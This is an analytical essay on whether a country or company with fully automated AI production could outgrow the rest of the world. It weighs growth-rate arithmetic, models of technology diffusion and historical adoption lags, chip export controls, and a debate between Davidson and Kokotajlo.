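To outgrow the rest of the world combined this way, a leading country must first produce more than half of world output. Davidson's estimates for the United States and China assume a rise like that of Britain, whose share of world output grew about eightfold between 1500 and 1900.

But Britain's rise was very slow. Its odds increased eightfold over 400 years, an accumulated differential of 2.08, which averages about half a percentage point a year. To match that increase in 20 years, a country would have to outgrow the rest of the world by more than ten percentage points a year.

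Much of the rise also came before the industrial revolution. In Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Britain's share of world output grew from 1.1% in 1500 to 2.9% in 1700. From 1700 to the peak in 1870, the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose only 3.3-fold. Using this smaller factor gives a very different result.

| Starting share | After an eightfold rise in odds | After a 3.3-fold rise |
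|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates (26%) | 74% | 54% |
| China, market rates (17%) | 62% | 41% |
| United States, PPP (14.6%) | 58% | 36% |
| China, PPP (19.6%) | 66% | 45% |

With the 3.3-fold rise, only the United States passes half of world output, and only at market exchange rates. A different example could just as easily make the case look stronger, since the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose about 20-fold between 1820 and 1950.

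Britain's starting point further weakens the comparison. When Britain had 1% of world output, it could grow eightfold and still trade with a world economy many times its size. If a country went from 26% to 74% of world output, the rest of the world would go from almost three times its size to about a third of its size. The country would have to make far more of what it needs, and its rivals would have more reason to respond.

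About half of Britain's rise came from its growing share of the world's population, and the other half from higher relative income. In an automated economy, machine workers could take the place of population growth, and their number could grow much faster than Britain's population did. That is a reason to expect AI to change countries' shares of world output faster than the industrial revolution did, but it doesn't support a factor of eight. Estimates of how much faster the leader would grow, and for how long, are a better basis for the calculation.

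### The cost of cutting off trade

If a leader stopped trading with everyone else, the effect on its odds would depend on how much output each side kept:

new odds = old odds × (fraction the leader keeps / fraction the followers keep)

A leader with 52% of world output could lose its narrow majority in a break. If it kept 85% of its output while the followers kept 95% of theirs, its share would fall to 49%. If growth rises with size, the followers would then grow faster than the leader.

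A leader that cuts off trade before it reaches half of world output must grow faster to make up for any proportional loss beyond the followers'. Suppose it starts at 26% of world output, then loses two thirds of its own output while the followers lose half of theirs. The accumulated growth differential it needs to reach half rises from 1.05 to 1.45. With a growth differential of 16 points a year, it reaches half 2.5 years later than it otherwise would.

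Davidson thinks a leader might accept even a threefold fall in output. If output doubled every year or every week, he argues, the economy would soon recover. Recovery time would depend on how fast the economy was growing before the break and whether the fall in output also slows growth.

| Growth before the break | Recovery time if growth falls with output | Recovery time if the growth rate stays the same |
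|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 67 years | 37 years |
| 18% a year | 11 years | 6 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Doubling every week | 20 days | 11 days |

If output already doubles about once a week, the leader can make up the fall in output from cutting off trade in only a few weeks. In the example that starts at 52% of world output, the leader grows that fast only once it produces 99%. Near the 50% threshold, where cutting off trade might change the outcome, making up the same fall could take years or decades.

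Davidson considers gradual separation more plausible. The leader would replace foreign suppliers one by one, and its output would keep rising, though more slowly. If this narrowed the gap between the leader's annual growth rate and the followers' from 16 percentage points to 11, a country that started at 26% of world output would take 9.5 years to reach half instead of 6.5.

### Whether the majority would split again

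If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrow the other 49, the 51 could later split again, 26 against 25. Davidson replies mainly that a shared ideology or a national government could hold the group together. He also suggests that people might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split.

The reply about governments depends on the state keeping control of whoever owns the machines. Davidson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, including its own country. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than his estimate of $400 trillion for everyone else. He thinks monthly doubling is unlikely immediately after AI can do all human work, but more plausible after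 a further burst of progress in AI software. He also expects the government to have strong security reasons to step in.

Even people who foresee a second split might go ahead with the first. Suppose only numbers matter, and any majority will leave the rest behind if it expects to stay together afterwards. A group of two will stay together, because neither person outnumbers the other. A group of three will split, because two of them can exclude the third and then stay together. A group of four will stay together, because any three who excluded the fourth would then split themselves. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 will stay together. So 64 of the 100 people could leave the other 36 behind and expect to stay together. The exact numbers depend on everyone being equally rich, and countries are not equally rich.

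Repeated splits would also require enormous growth. A group that starts with 51% of world output must grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%. If 26 of its 51 members then broke away, they would need to grow by a similar factor to leave the other 25 equally far behind. Two rounds would multiply the winners' output by almost six million, far beyond what the Earth's energy supply could support unless each unit of output needed much less energy.

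## Calculating how spreading technology limits the leader's share

If other countries copy the leader's technology, the leader's growth advantage shrinks and may reach zero before it produces half of world output. In that case, its share stops rising and never passes half. A calculation that allows for copying therefore has to determine first whether the leader would pass half, and then estimate when.

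The limit on the leader's share depends on how followers copy its technology. They might receive every advance a fixed number of years late, catch up faster the further behind they fall, or be able to absorb new technology only so fast. Economists have a simple equation for each case, and the equations give very different results for the same leader.

### A fixed lag

Latham-Proença treats copying as a delay. Automation adds a boost, b, to the leader's growth rate, and followers receive the same boost D years later. If both sides would otherwise grow at the same rate, the growth differential at time t is

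d(t) = b(t) − b(t−D)

The accumulated differential is then the boost the leader has already received minus the boost the followers have received. Followers have had everything the leader had up to D years ago, so only the leader's last D years remain. Once the boost has levelled off at B, those years add up to B·D, and the leader's odds have risen by a factor of

e^(BD)

After that both sides grow at the same rate, and the gap stays where it is. The leader reaches half of world output only if

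B·D ≥ ln((1−s)/s)

In Latham-Proença's central case, full automation adds 16 percentage points to growth and the lag is 10 years, which he bases on how slowly earlier technologies spread. This multiplies the leader's odds by e^1.6, or 4.95. The table shows the share that would result from each working share, and how large a boost each would need with other lags.

| Starting share | Boost needed with a 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag | Final share with 16 points and 10 years |
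|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates (26%) | 21 points | 10.5 points | 5.2 points | 64% |
| China, market rates (17%) | 32 points | 15.9 points | 7.9 points | 50.4% |
| United States, PPP (14.6%) | 35 points | 17.7 points | 8.8 points | 46% |
| China, PPP (19.6%) | 28 points | 14.1 points | 7.1 points | 55% |
| China, manufacturing (30%) | 17 points | 8.5 points | 4.2 points | 68% |

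The choice between market exchange rates and PPP made little difference to the crossing date when growth was fast, but with a fixed lag, the choice can determine whether the United States crosses at all.

If a leader passes half comfortably, the followers' later boost hardly delays the date. If automation takes 15 years, as Latham-Proença assumes, a leader that starts at 26% passes half after about 15.5 years, four months later than if followers never received the boost. A leader that starts at 17% is delayed more, from about 18.5 years to about 23, because followers are already speeding up by the time it nears half.

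Results this close to half are sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Latham-Proença compares two paths for the same developing economy, one with the delay and one without, so its ordinary growth cancels out, but it doesn't cancel when comparing different countries. He puts ordinary growth at 2.5% in developing economies and 2% at the frontier. If all followers had that extra half point, the United States would have 61% of world output after 25 years instead of 64%. China, starting from 17%, would peak at about 47%, short of half.

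The assumption that followers eventually get the same boost matters more. Suppose the leader automates fully, while followers get their boost 10 years later and automate only three quarters of the remaining human tasks. Under Latham-Proença's formula, the leader would keep growing 5.9 percentage points a year faster than the followers. If each side's boost arrived all at once, the United States would pass half of world output after about 13 years, even starting from its PPP share. Latham-Proença acknowledges that a shortfall of this kind is possible and that no value of D can represent it.

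### Why faster progress can shorten the lead

The boost and the lag are not independent. Machines become cheaper than people later in countries where wages are low, or where machines are expensive to finance, power and maintain. In Latham-Proença's model, the lag is the time that falling machine costs take to make up for that disadvantage:

D = h · log₂(cost disadvantage)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the follower country than in the leading one, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is 10 years.

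If machine costs halved every 18 months instead, the leader would automate sooner, but the lag would fall to five years. The final boost would still be 16 points, so the leader's odds would rise only 2.2-fold, and the United States would end with 44% of world output at market exchange rates rather than 64%. Anyone who forecasts both very fast automation and a long lag therefore needs another reason for the lag, such as export controls or secrecy.

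### Measuring the lead in doublings

A one-year lag is short if output doubles every 30 years but very long if it doubles every month, so leads are easier to compare by counting how many extra doublings the leader gains before the followers get the same boost. A leader with 26% of world output needs about 1.5 extra doublings to reach half, because the rest of the world produces about 2.8 times as much as it does, and 2^1.5 is about 2.8. From 17% it needs 2.3, and from 14.6% it needs 2.5.

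With a boost of 16 percentage points to its annual growth rate, the leader would take 6.5 years to complete 1.5 extra doublings of output, but it would take less than seven weeks if its output doubled every month.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* proposes a similar rule for technological leads that confer a decisive strategic advantage. It suggests that a 30-year lead was not enough to confer one during much of human history, but plausibly was during and after the industrial revolution. If the lead needed shrinks in proportion to the speed-up in progress, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in future. Leads of that length are fairly common today.

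Counting doublings also shows how demanding the one-company scenario in Forethought's essay is. Davidson's company has to turn $1 trillion of capital into more than $400 trillion. Even $1 trillion of purchases a year would add little by comparison, so the company has to build machines that build more machines. The lag is the time until a rival automates its own AI research and acquires a similar number of chips. Davidson generously allows nine months after the company has its first $1 trillion of capital.

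The company's starting share is 1/401, or 0.25%. Multiplying its capital by 400 takes 8.6 doublings, so it needs about one doubling a month. If it doubled its capital nine times and rivals then grew as fast as it did, it would keep 56% of the total.

At a slightly slower pace, the company would fall well short of half the total. If its capital doubled every five weeks, it would have about $223 trillion after nine months, or 36% of the total. If its capital doubled every six weeks, it would have 18%. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need a lead of more than eight years to reach half. A monopoly on AI would help the company only to the extent that it let machines build more machines faster.

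### Catching up faster from further behind

Economists used a fixed lag long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) wanted to explain why education makes economies more productive. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier. In their first model, the technology in use is the best that was available some years earlier, and the lag is shorter where managers have more education.

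They thought it unreasonable to assume the same lag however profitable the unused techniques were. A firm loses little by waiting if the best available technology is only slightly better than what it already has, but it loses a lot if that technology is five times as productive.

Their alternative makes the speed of adoption depend on the size of the gap. Let T be the best available technology, here the leader's, and A the technology that followers use. Then

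growth of A = φ · (T − A)/A

where φ is the catch-up speed, the fraction of the remaining gap that followers close each year. Suppose φ is 5% and the leader's technology is 40% better than the followers'. The followers' technology then improves by 5% of 40%, or 2% a year. If the leader's technology also improves by 2% a year, the ratio between them stays the same.

Now suppose the leader speeds up to 18%. At first the followers still grow at 2%, so the gap widens. As it widens there is more to copy, and their growth rises until it also reaches 18%. At that point the leader's technology is 4.6 times as good as theirs. In general, if the leader's technology grows at a steady rate g, followers settle at a fraction of the leader's level equal to

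φ/(φ + g)

When the leader's growth rises permanently from 2% to 18% a year, followers fall from 71% of the leader's level to 22%. They are 8.5 years behind instead of 17, because the leader takes much less time to grow by the same amount.

To turn this into shares of world output, suppose that each side's output rises in proportion to its technology and that the starting gap is the settled one at 2% growth. Faster growth then multiplies the leader's odds by (φ + g)/(φ + 2%), and the growth rate it needs to reach half is

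g = (φ + 2%) · (1−s)/s − φ

| Starting share | Lasting growth needed if φ is 5% | φ is 10% | φ is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates (26%) | 15% | 24% | 43% |
| China, market rates (17%) | 29% | 49% | 87% |
| United States, PPP (14.6%) | 36% | 60% | 109% |
| China, PPP (19.6%) | 24% | 39% | 70% |
| China, manufacturing (30%) | 11% | 18% | 31% |

At 18% growth, the United States passes half of world output at market exchange rates only if followers close less than 6.7% of the gap each year. Starting from its PPP share, the limit is 1.3%. Both conditions are much harder to meet than those under a 10-year lag.

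The models differ most when growth is very fast. The leader's advantage rises exponentially with the boost if the lag is fixed, but only linearly with the growth rate in the Nelson–Phelps model. If the leader's economy doubled every year, a fixed 10-year lag would multiply its odds by more than 800. The Nelson–Phelps model would multiply them by about 11 with a catch-up speed of 5%, and by 4 with a catch-up speed of 20%.

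The required growth also depends on the starting gap. With a φ of 5% and 2% growth, the gap settles with followers at 71% of the leader's level. If they were actually at half the leader's level, they would already be catching up before automation began, and the United States would need lasting growth of 23% instead of 15%.

Followers might also choose to do less research of their own. *Catch-up and Fall-back through Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2014) models copying as more productive the further a follower is from the frontier. Some followers therefore do best by falling back to a certain distance behind the leader and copying its discoveries. A large gap can then persist even though followers could narrow it.

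### A ceiling on followers' growth

The Nelson–Phelps model predicts that technology improves very quickly in countries that are very far behind the leader. If φ is 10% and a country is at 5% of the leader's level, its technology should improve by 190% a year. In reality, such a country may lack the engineers, suppliers and power stations to use most of what the leader has invented.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare the Nelson–Phelps equation with a variant in which distance slows copying down. In the variant,

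growth of A = g_own + c · (1 − A/T)

Here g_own is the growth followers achieve through their own inventions, and c sets the speed of copying. The term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so followers cannot grow faster than g_own + c, however far behind they are. The difference from the Nelson–Phelps model is small when followers are close to the leader but becomes very large as they fall further behind.

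| Followers' level relative to the leader | Growth from copying, Nelson–Phelps, φ = 10% | Growth from copying with a ceiling, c = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 5% | 190% | 9.5% |

If the leader grows more slowly than the ceiling, followers' technology settles at a stable fraction of the leader's, as in the Nelson–Phelps model. If the leader grows faster than the ceiling, followers never match its growth rate, so their technology falls towards zero as a fraction of the leader's. The leader will then pass half of world output from any starting share, as long as its growth lasts.

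Suppose followers invent nothing themselves and c is 10%, so their growth can't exceed 10% a year. If the gap again starts where it settles at 2% growth, the United States would need lasting growth of only 7.2% to pass half of world output, starting from its share at market exchange rates. In the Nelson–Phelps model with the same speed of copying, it would need 24%. The starting share also matters much less than before, since the United States would need 8.6% if it started from its PPP share.

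Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two equations on data from 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured growth in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of capital and labour. They fitted a formula with an adjustable exponent that equals −1 in the Nelson–Phelps model and 1 in the model with a ceiling. Their main estimates were 2.3 and 3.2, depending on whether they included a constant term. These estimates are imprecise, but they favour a ceiling. When they used each country's average schooling over the period instead of its level in 1960, the estimate was close to 1, but its margin of error included zero.

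In their model, both the speed of copying and a country's own inventiveness depend on education. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This supports the model less than it seems to, because they estimated the threshold from the same data, and countries with little schooling in 1960 had many other disadvantages. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

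A leader might now escape from more than four small economies, because the threshold depends on how fast the leader grows, and American productivity grew at an ordinary pace in this period. A country that can absorb new technology at 10% a year can easily keep up with a frontier that moves at 2%, but would fall steadily behind one that moved at 18%. Twentieth-century data can't show the maximum rate at which countries such as Germany or Japan can absorb technology, because no leader has ever grown fast enough to test it.

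### What decides between the models

How much spreading technology limits the leader's share depends largely on whether the leader's growth comes from ideas or from machines. A country can copy a robot design without taking it away from its inventor, but a robot belongs to someone, and getting another means paying for it to be built and delivered. Latham-Proença thinks followers could outgrow the leader after the transition only if growth by then came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy freely. The Nelson–Phelps model describes the spread of knowledge, so it fits such an economy better than one that grows by accumulating factories.

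Sytsma's model for RAND separates these possibilities by tracking how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc has deployed it, and how much hardware and capital the bloc has accumulated. A leaked design could close the technology gap immediately but leave the hardware gap unchanged. If followers could then build machines as fast as the leader once did, they would repeat its path some years later, as in the fixed-lag model. If they lacked the power supply or precision tools to do so, they would face a ceiling, at least until they had built those too.

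Incentives are one reason to favour the Nelson–Phelps model. Past technologies such as tractors and telephones offered ordinary returns. Latham-Proença expects that much larger returns would speed up adoption where a lack of incentive was the obstacle, but would help less where countries are short of foreign currency, electricity or skills, or where machine makers sell first to countries with high wages.

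The leader's lead also depends on whether copying speeds up as progress does. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay argued that leaks, spying and the gradual spread of ideas happen at a human pace, so if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, ideas would not reach the United States 100 times faster. The lag would then stay the same while the boost grew, and the leader would gain far more doublings before others caught up.

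But followers would also have AI, though less advanced, and could use it to study the leader's products and redesign their own factories. If AI sped up copying as much as invention, the lag would shrink in proportion as growth rose, and the number of extra doublings would stay the same. The reader's argument is strongest for secrets that people have to steal or explain to one another, and weaker for products sold abroad, which an automated laboratory could take apart.

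### When the leader's growth slows

In all three models, followers keep gaining after the leader slows down. Nelson and Phelps show that if the best available technology stops improving, the gap shrinks towards zero at any catch-up speed. In Latham-Proença's model, if the leader's boost fades away (a future he calls "the fade"), followers keep receiving theirs for another D years and recover everything they had lost.

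Suppose the United States starts with 26% of world output, grows at 18% a year for 20 years, and then returns to 2% growth. In the table, the country's growth rate changes all at once.

| Model | Passes half | Share in year 20 | Falls back below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag of 10 years | Year 6.5 | 64% | 3.5 years after the slowdown |
| Nelson–Phelps, φ = 5% | Year 11.7 | 53% | 10 months after the slowdown |
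| Nelson–Phelps, φ = 10% | Never | 45% | Does not apply |
| Ceiling of 10% on followers' growth | Year 8.2 | 76% | 18 years after the slowdown |

In every case the American share eventually returns to 26%. With a fixed lag, it does so 10 years after the slowdown. In the Nelson–Phelps case with a φ of 5%, it is still about 35% after 10 years and 30% after 20. If American growth stopped instead of returning to 2%, followers would also close the gap that existed before automation, and the share would fall to about 20%.

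In the Nelson–Phelps case, the leader's majority ends quickly because the technology gap that let followers match 18% growth remains when the leader slows. Followers keep growing at more than 17% a year while the leader grows at 2%, so a lead of 53% to 47% disappears within months. With a ceiling, the majority lasts longer because the leader builds up a much larger one and followers can't use the whole gap to catch up.

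Followers take much longer to close the technology gap completely than to end the leader's majority of world output. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same kind of equation to AI capability instead of output, and adds the follower's own research. In its illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy and it has to rely on its own slower research. If the leader slows down without halting, the follower eventually overtakes it only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone. A majority of world output is less secure than a lead in capability, because followers that are larger in total can end the majority while still well behind in technology.

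Growth might also settle at a high rate instead of fading. With a fixed lag or in the Nelson–Phelps model, the leader would then keep its share for as long as the high growth lasted. The Earth's limited resources would eventually end that growth.

### Claiming resources while ahead

A leader would prevent this reversal if it followed Davidson's proposal to claim resources in space while it is still ahead. In Forethought's essay, he also mentions unclaimed resources such as the high seas, but he considers the sun's energy by far the most important because using all of it might raise output a billionfold if there were enough raw materials.

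The weaker form of the argument requires only that countries claim resources in space in proportion to their output at the time. The leader's share would not rise, but followers could no longer reduce it by copying its technology, because a country with no place to put solar collectors gains little from knowing how to build them. Earth's resources would be negligible by comparison, so each country's share of the solar system would determine its share of output from then on.

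Timing is a problem for this version. With a φ of 5%, the United States in the example above has a majority for only about 10 years. It would have to claim resources in space during those years, and then hold them for much longer before they made up most of its economy. Even at 18% growth, output would take 115 years to rise a billionfold.

In the stronger form, a country with 60% of output takes more than 90% of the resources, or nearly all of them. Davidson leaves open whether this is possible. The first country to arrive might be able to keep others out, and a country that controlled over 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly claim those beyond it too. But other countries would have strong reasons to resist if they saw they were about to become permanently insignificant. He suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty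 on Earth, though this would not protect their share of world output.

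## Estimating how fast followers would copy an automated leader

On average, new technologies have reached countries more than 40 years after their invention. Recent ones have arrived much sooner, and the internet took about six years. This difference could decide whether a leader passes half of world output. If full automation adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, a leader that starts with 26% of world output passes half only if followers get the same boost at least 6.5 years later.

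### How long technologies took to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

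They inferred when a technology arrived in a country from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, a country gains most from the first few versions of a technology it adopts, so use grows very fast at first and then more steadily. If growth in telephone use is still slowing in one country but has already settled in a similar one, telephones probably reached the first country later.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an earlier draft of the same paper, traced 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and only 18% to differences between countries. An estimate for automated factories therefore depends heavily on which past technologies they resemble. But countries can also shorten their lags while catching up with the richest economies, as Japan did from the late nineteenth century and South Korea and the other East Asian "Tigers" did after 1950.

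A country can have a technology but hardly use it, so Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both when a technology arrived and how intensively each country went on to use it, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They assumed that each technology's use follows the same-shaped curve in every country. When they relaxed that assumption, the estimated lags in arrival stayed very close to the original ones.

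New technologies now reach countries sooner after their invention, and the lag has fallen most outside the West. Based on trend lines, a technology invented in 1900 typically took 20 years to reach Western countries, a group that includes Japan, and 34 years to reach the others. For a technology invented in 1980, the lags are 11 and 14 years.

By contrast, the gap in how intensively countries use technologies widened. The same kind of trend line shows non-Western countries using technologies from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries, but technologies from 1980 only 25% as intensively. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the two trends together widen the income gap between Western and other countries 2.9-fold from 1820 to 2000, compared with an actual widening of 3.9-fold. Comin and Mestieri attribute the twentieth-century divergence to intensity of use, so the year in which the first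 robots reach a country may be a poor guide to when robots transform its economy.

The gap in use may have begun to close. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power to the older data. It found that developing countries were also catching up in how intensively they used technologies invented after 1990. But the only such technologies in its data are three generations of mobile network, and it counted everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they used it.

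### The lag behind the leader

Measuring a follower's lag from the date of invention overstates the leader's advantage, because the leader also takes time to adopt its own inventions. The gap between early and late adopters is a better guide. The table shows this gap, calculated from Fink and colleagues' estimates, with the tenth percentile of countries as early adopters and the ninetieth as late adopters.

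| Technology (year invented) | Years to reach early adopters | Years to reach late adopters | Gap in years | Developing countries' intensity of use, relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (1882) | 19 | 71 | 52 | 46% |
| Cars (1885) | 12 | 66 | 54 | 24% |
| Electric steel furnaces (1907) | 25 | 65 | 40 | 68% |
| Solar power (1954) | 39 | 65 | 26 | 81% |
| Personal computers (1973) | 11 | 17 | 6 | 50% |
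| Electric cars (1973) | 36 | 38 | 2 | 76% |
| Wind power (1978) | 13 | 33 | 20 | 99% |
| Internet (1983) | 1 | 9 | 8 | 44% |

The invention date can be a misleading starting point for measuring how fast a technology spreads between countries. Electric cars took 36 years to get from a prototype to the first countries' roads, but then reached the late adopters within two more years. That estimate covers only 21 countries. Computers and the internet also spread quickly. Solar and wind power took 20 years or more, even though they are recent and many countries wanted them. An automated economy needs both fast-spreading and slow-spreading technologies, and its software could spread much faster than its power plants and factories.

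Latham-Proença used similar gaps to choose his central lag of 10 years for poor countries. He started with six to eight years, based on computers, mobile phones and the internet, then added a few years because poor countries use a technology less than rich ones even after they get it. He also gives real weight to lags of 15 and 20 years.

The added years depend on how fast use is growing in the leading country. If it grows by 18% a year, a country that uses a technology 47% as intensively is about four years behind, which makes the total lag 10 to 12 years. If it grows by 10% a year, the same country is almost eight years behind, and the total lag is 14 to 16 years.

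Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *World Technology Usage Lags*, combined both delays in one number by measuring how long ago the United States used a technology as intensively as another country uses it now. Vietnam, for example, had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind. Across ten technologies and 185 countries, these lags were often about as long as the lags in income per person.

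China's lag behind America in average income is a poor estimate of how long Chinese factories would take to copy an American robot. China's income per person is a third of America's, which at 2% growth puts it 55 years behind. But a national average includes farms and small shops that use little modern technology, while a country's best manufacturers may be level with the leader's.

### Measured catch-up speeds

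*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) provides the nearest historical estimate for models in which followers close a fixed fraction of the gap each year. It covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. Within a typical technology, countries converged by 4% a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If the two groups counted equally in the average, the speeds were about 6% a year for the newer technologies and 2% for the older ones.

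These speeds imply lags similar to the ones above. In the Nelson–Phelps model, followers that close 4% of the gap each year settle 20 years behind a leader growing at 2% a year. Followers that close 6% settle 14 years behind, and those that close 12% settle eight years behind.

However, countries converge more easily in their use of one technology than in their whole economies. Once almost everyone in the leading country has a telephone, other countries can catch up in telephones without inventing or importing anything new. An automated leader would keep adding new kinds of machine, so followers would always have more to copy.

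### Who uses AI now

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and anyone can download many of the Chinese models. Copying has helped Chinese developers keep up. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developers copied American training techniques and improved on them. The gap can be even smaller for countries without leading AI companies, because their firms can often buy access to American models as soon as they come out.

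Countries differ much more in their use of AI than in their access to it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by its share of the working-age population. A ratio of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population.

| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population |
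|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 |

People in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as people in Nigeria. The five countries with the highest use per person were all outside the United States, so rich followers can adopt a new AI product at least as readily as the country that makes it. But the data cover only one company's chatbot, and a conversation with it may add nothing to economic output.

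Part of the difference comes from the kind of work people do. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each country's work current AI could speed up. Office and knowledge jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. The estimates predicted how much each country used AI in data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Rich countries also have better internet access and more money to spend on AI, so the mix of jobs may not be the main cause.

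*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) covers physical machinery as well as AI. The researchers used a language model to judge whether existing technology could economically take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries, given local conditions. The share of tasks that met this standard ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

The same study measures how much local conditions hold automation back. In low-income countries, 43% of tasks would be worth automating under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. These figures are based on a language model's judgments, although adding those judgments to a standard forecast improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. The figures suggest that rich followers could use most of an automated leader's methods almost at once, and that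 poor ones would first need better power supplies, machinery and digital records, or higher wages.

### Why a lead in models is not a lead in factories

A six-month gap between two countries' models measures how much later the follower gets software of the same quality. To automate its economy, a country must also run that software on a huge number of chips, build robots, supply power and reorganise its firms. The leader has to do all this too, and new technology can spread slowly even within the country that develops it. Appel and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to get from American cities to farms, and that personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes.

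If the leader's economy ends up growing 16 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, a six-month head start raises its share of world output only from 26% to 27.6%. The head start matters much more if it gives the leader something that followers need years to match, such as a large stock of robots or control of scarce equipment.

A country's lag in automation can also be shorter than its lag in models. China makes about 30% of the world's manufactured goods and already has favourable conditions for automation, so it might automate its factories first even if American models stayed ahead. In Germany, the automation lag might be the longer one, because firms could rent the best American AI and still wait years for enough robots and electricity to make full use of it.

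Chips are a barrier of this second kind, because a country that copies a model still needs hardware to run it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent the chips they cannot import.

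Suppose a follower has a tenth of the chips it needs to match the leader's present AI workforce, and its supply doubles every year. Even if it copies the model immediately, it will need 3.3 years to get enough chips. Export controls on chips target China but leave most rich countries free to buy, so they protect the lead of an American-led bloc more than that of the United States alone.

### The dispute between Davidson and Kokotajlo

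Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of six months could be enough. He argued in the comments on Forethought's essay that copying would stay at human speed while AI sped up the leader. At 100 times the normal pace, the leader would make 50 years of progress in six months. Engineers who took apart one of its robots might need months or years to understand it, and by then it would be obsolete.

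Kokotajlo also expects secrets to become easier to keep. Once AI systems do all the research, no employee knows enough to leak it, and foreign spies have nobody to recruit. A leader with better AI could also defend itself more easily against hackers.

Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. Someone who copies a product can start from the product itself or from what its maker has published, so copying should be easier than designing from scratch. He agreed that spying would decline but thought selling and publishing mattered more. American AI companies could earn far more by working with factories and workers worldwide than by working only in the United States.

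Kokotajlo and Davidson had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of people without advanced AI, and he accepted that countries with equally capable AI might copy almost as fast as the leader invented. Davidson was thinking of countries that used Chinese AI a few months behind the best, or American AI itself.

Even a lag of a few months might matter a great deal if AI were improving fast enough. Kokotajlo estimated that, at the fastest stage, AI from six months earlier would speed up research only about a hundredth as much as the leader's. Davidson conceded that Germany might then be unable to keep up by using Chinese AI. It might still be able to use American AI if several companies competed to sell it, even to German firms that wanted to copy other companies' products. A single company that made both the AI and the products would have good reason to refuse.

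Their other disagreement is about how soon factories can double. Davidson expects rapid software progress to end years before the industrial expansion does, which would give followers time to obtain equally good AI and start building. Kokotajlo agreed that followers could catch up, or nearly catch up, in that case. But he expects the two stages to overlap, so that the leader has more than half of the world's useful capital before anyone closes a six-month gap. Davidson accepted that this would be enough to outgrow the world, but he was less confident that capital would double in under three months so soon after the software advance.

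The table shows how much depends on how fast followers copy the leader. In it, the leader starts with 26% of world output and gains extra doublings of output at a steady pace until followers get the same boost.

| Time per extra doubling | Share after a 6-month lead | 1-year lead | 5-year lead | 10-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 28% | 29% | 46% | 67% |
| 1 year | 33% | 41% | 92% | Over 99% |
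| 3 months | 58% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 month | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The leader's economy has to double about every four months to reach half of world output within six months. That is three times as fast as the yearly doubling that Davidson and AI Frontiers estimate for physical capital under full automation. Kokotajlo's case depends on AI finding much faster ways to build, perhaps with microscopic machines. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could do this in under three months at between 5% and 50%.

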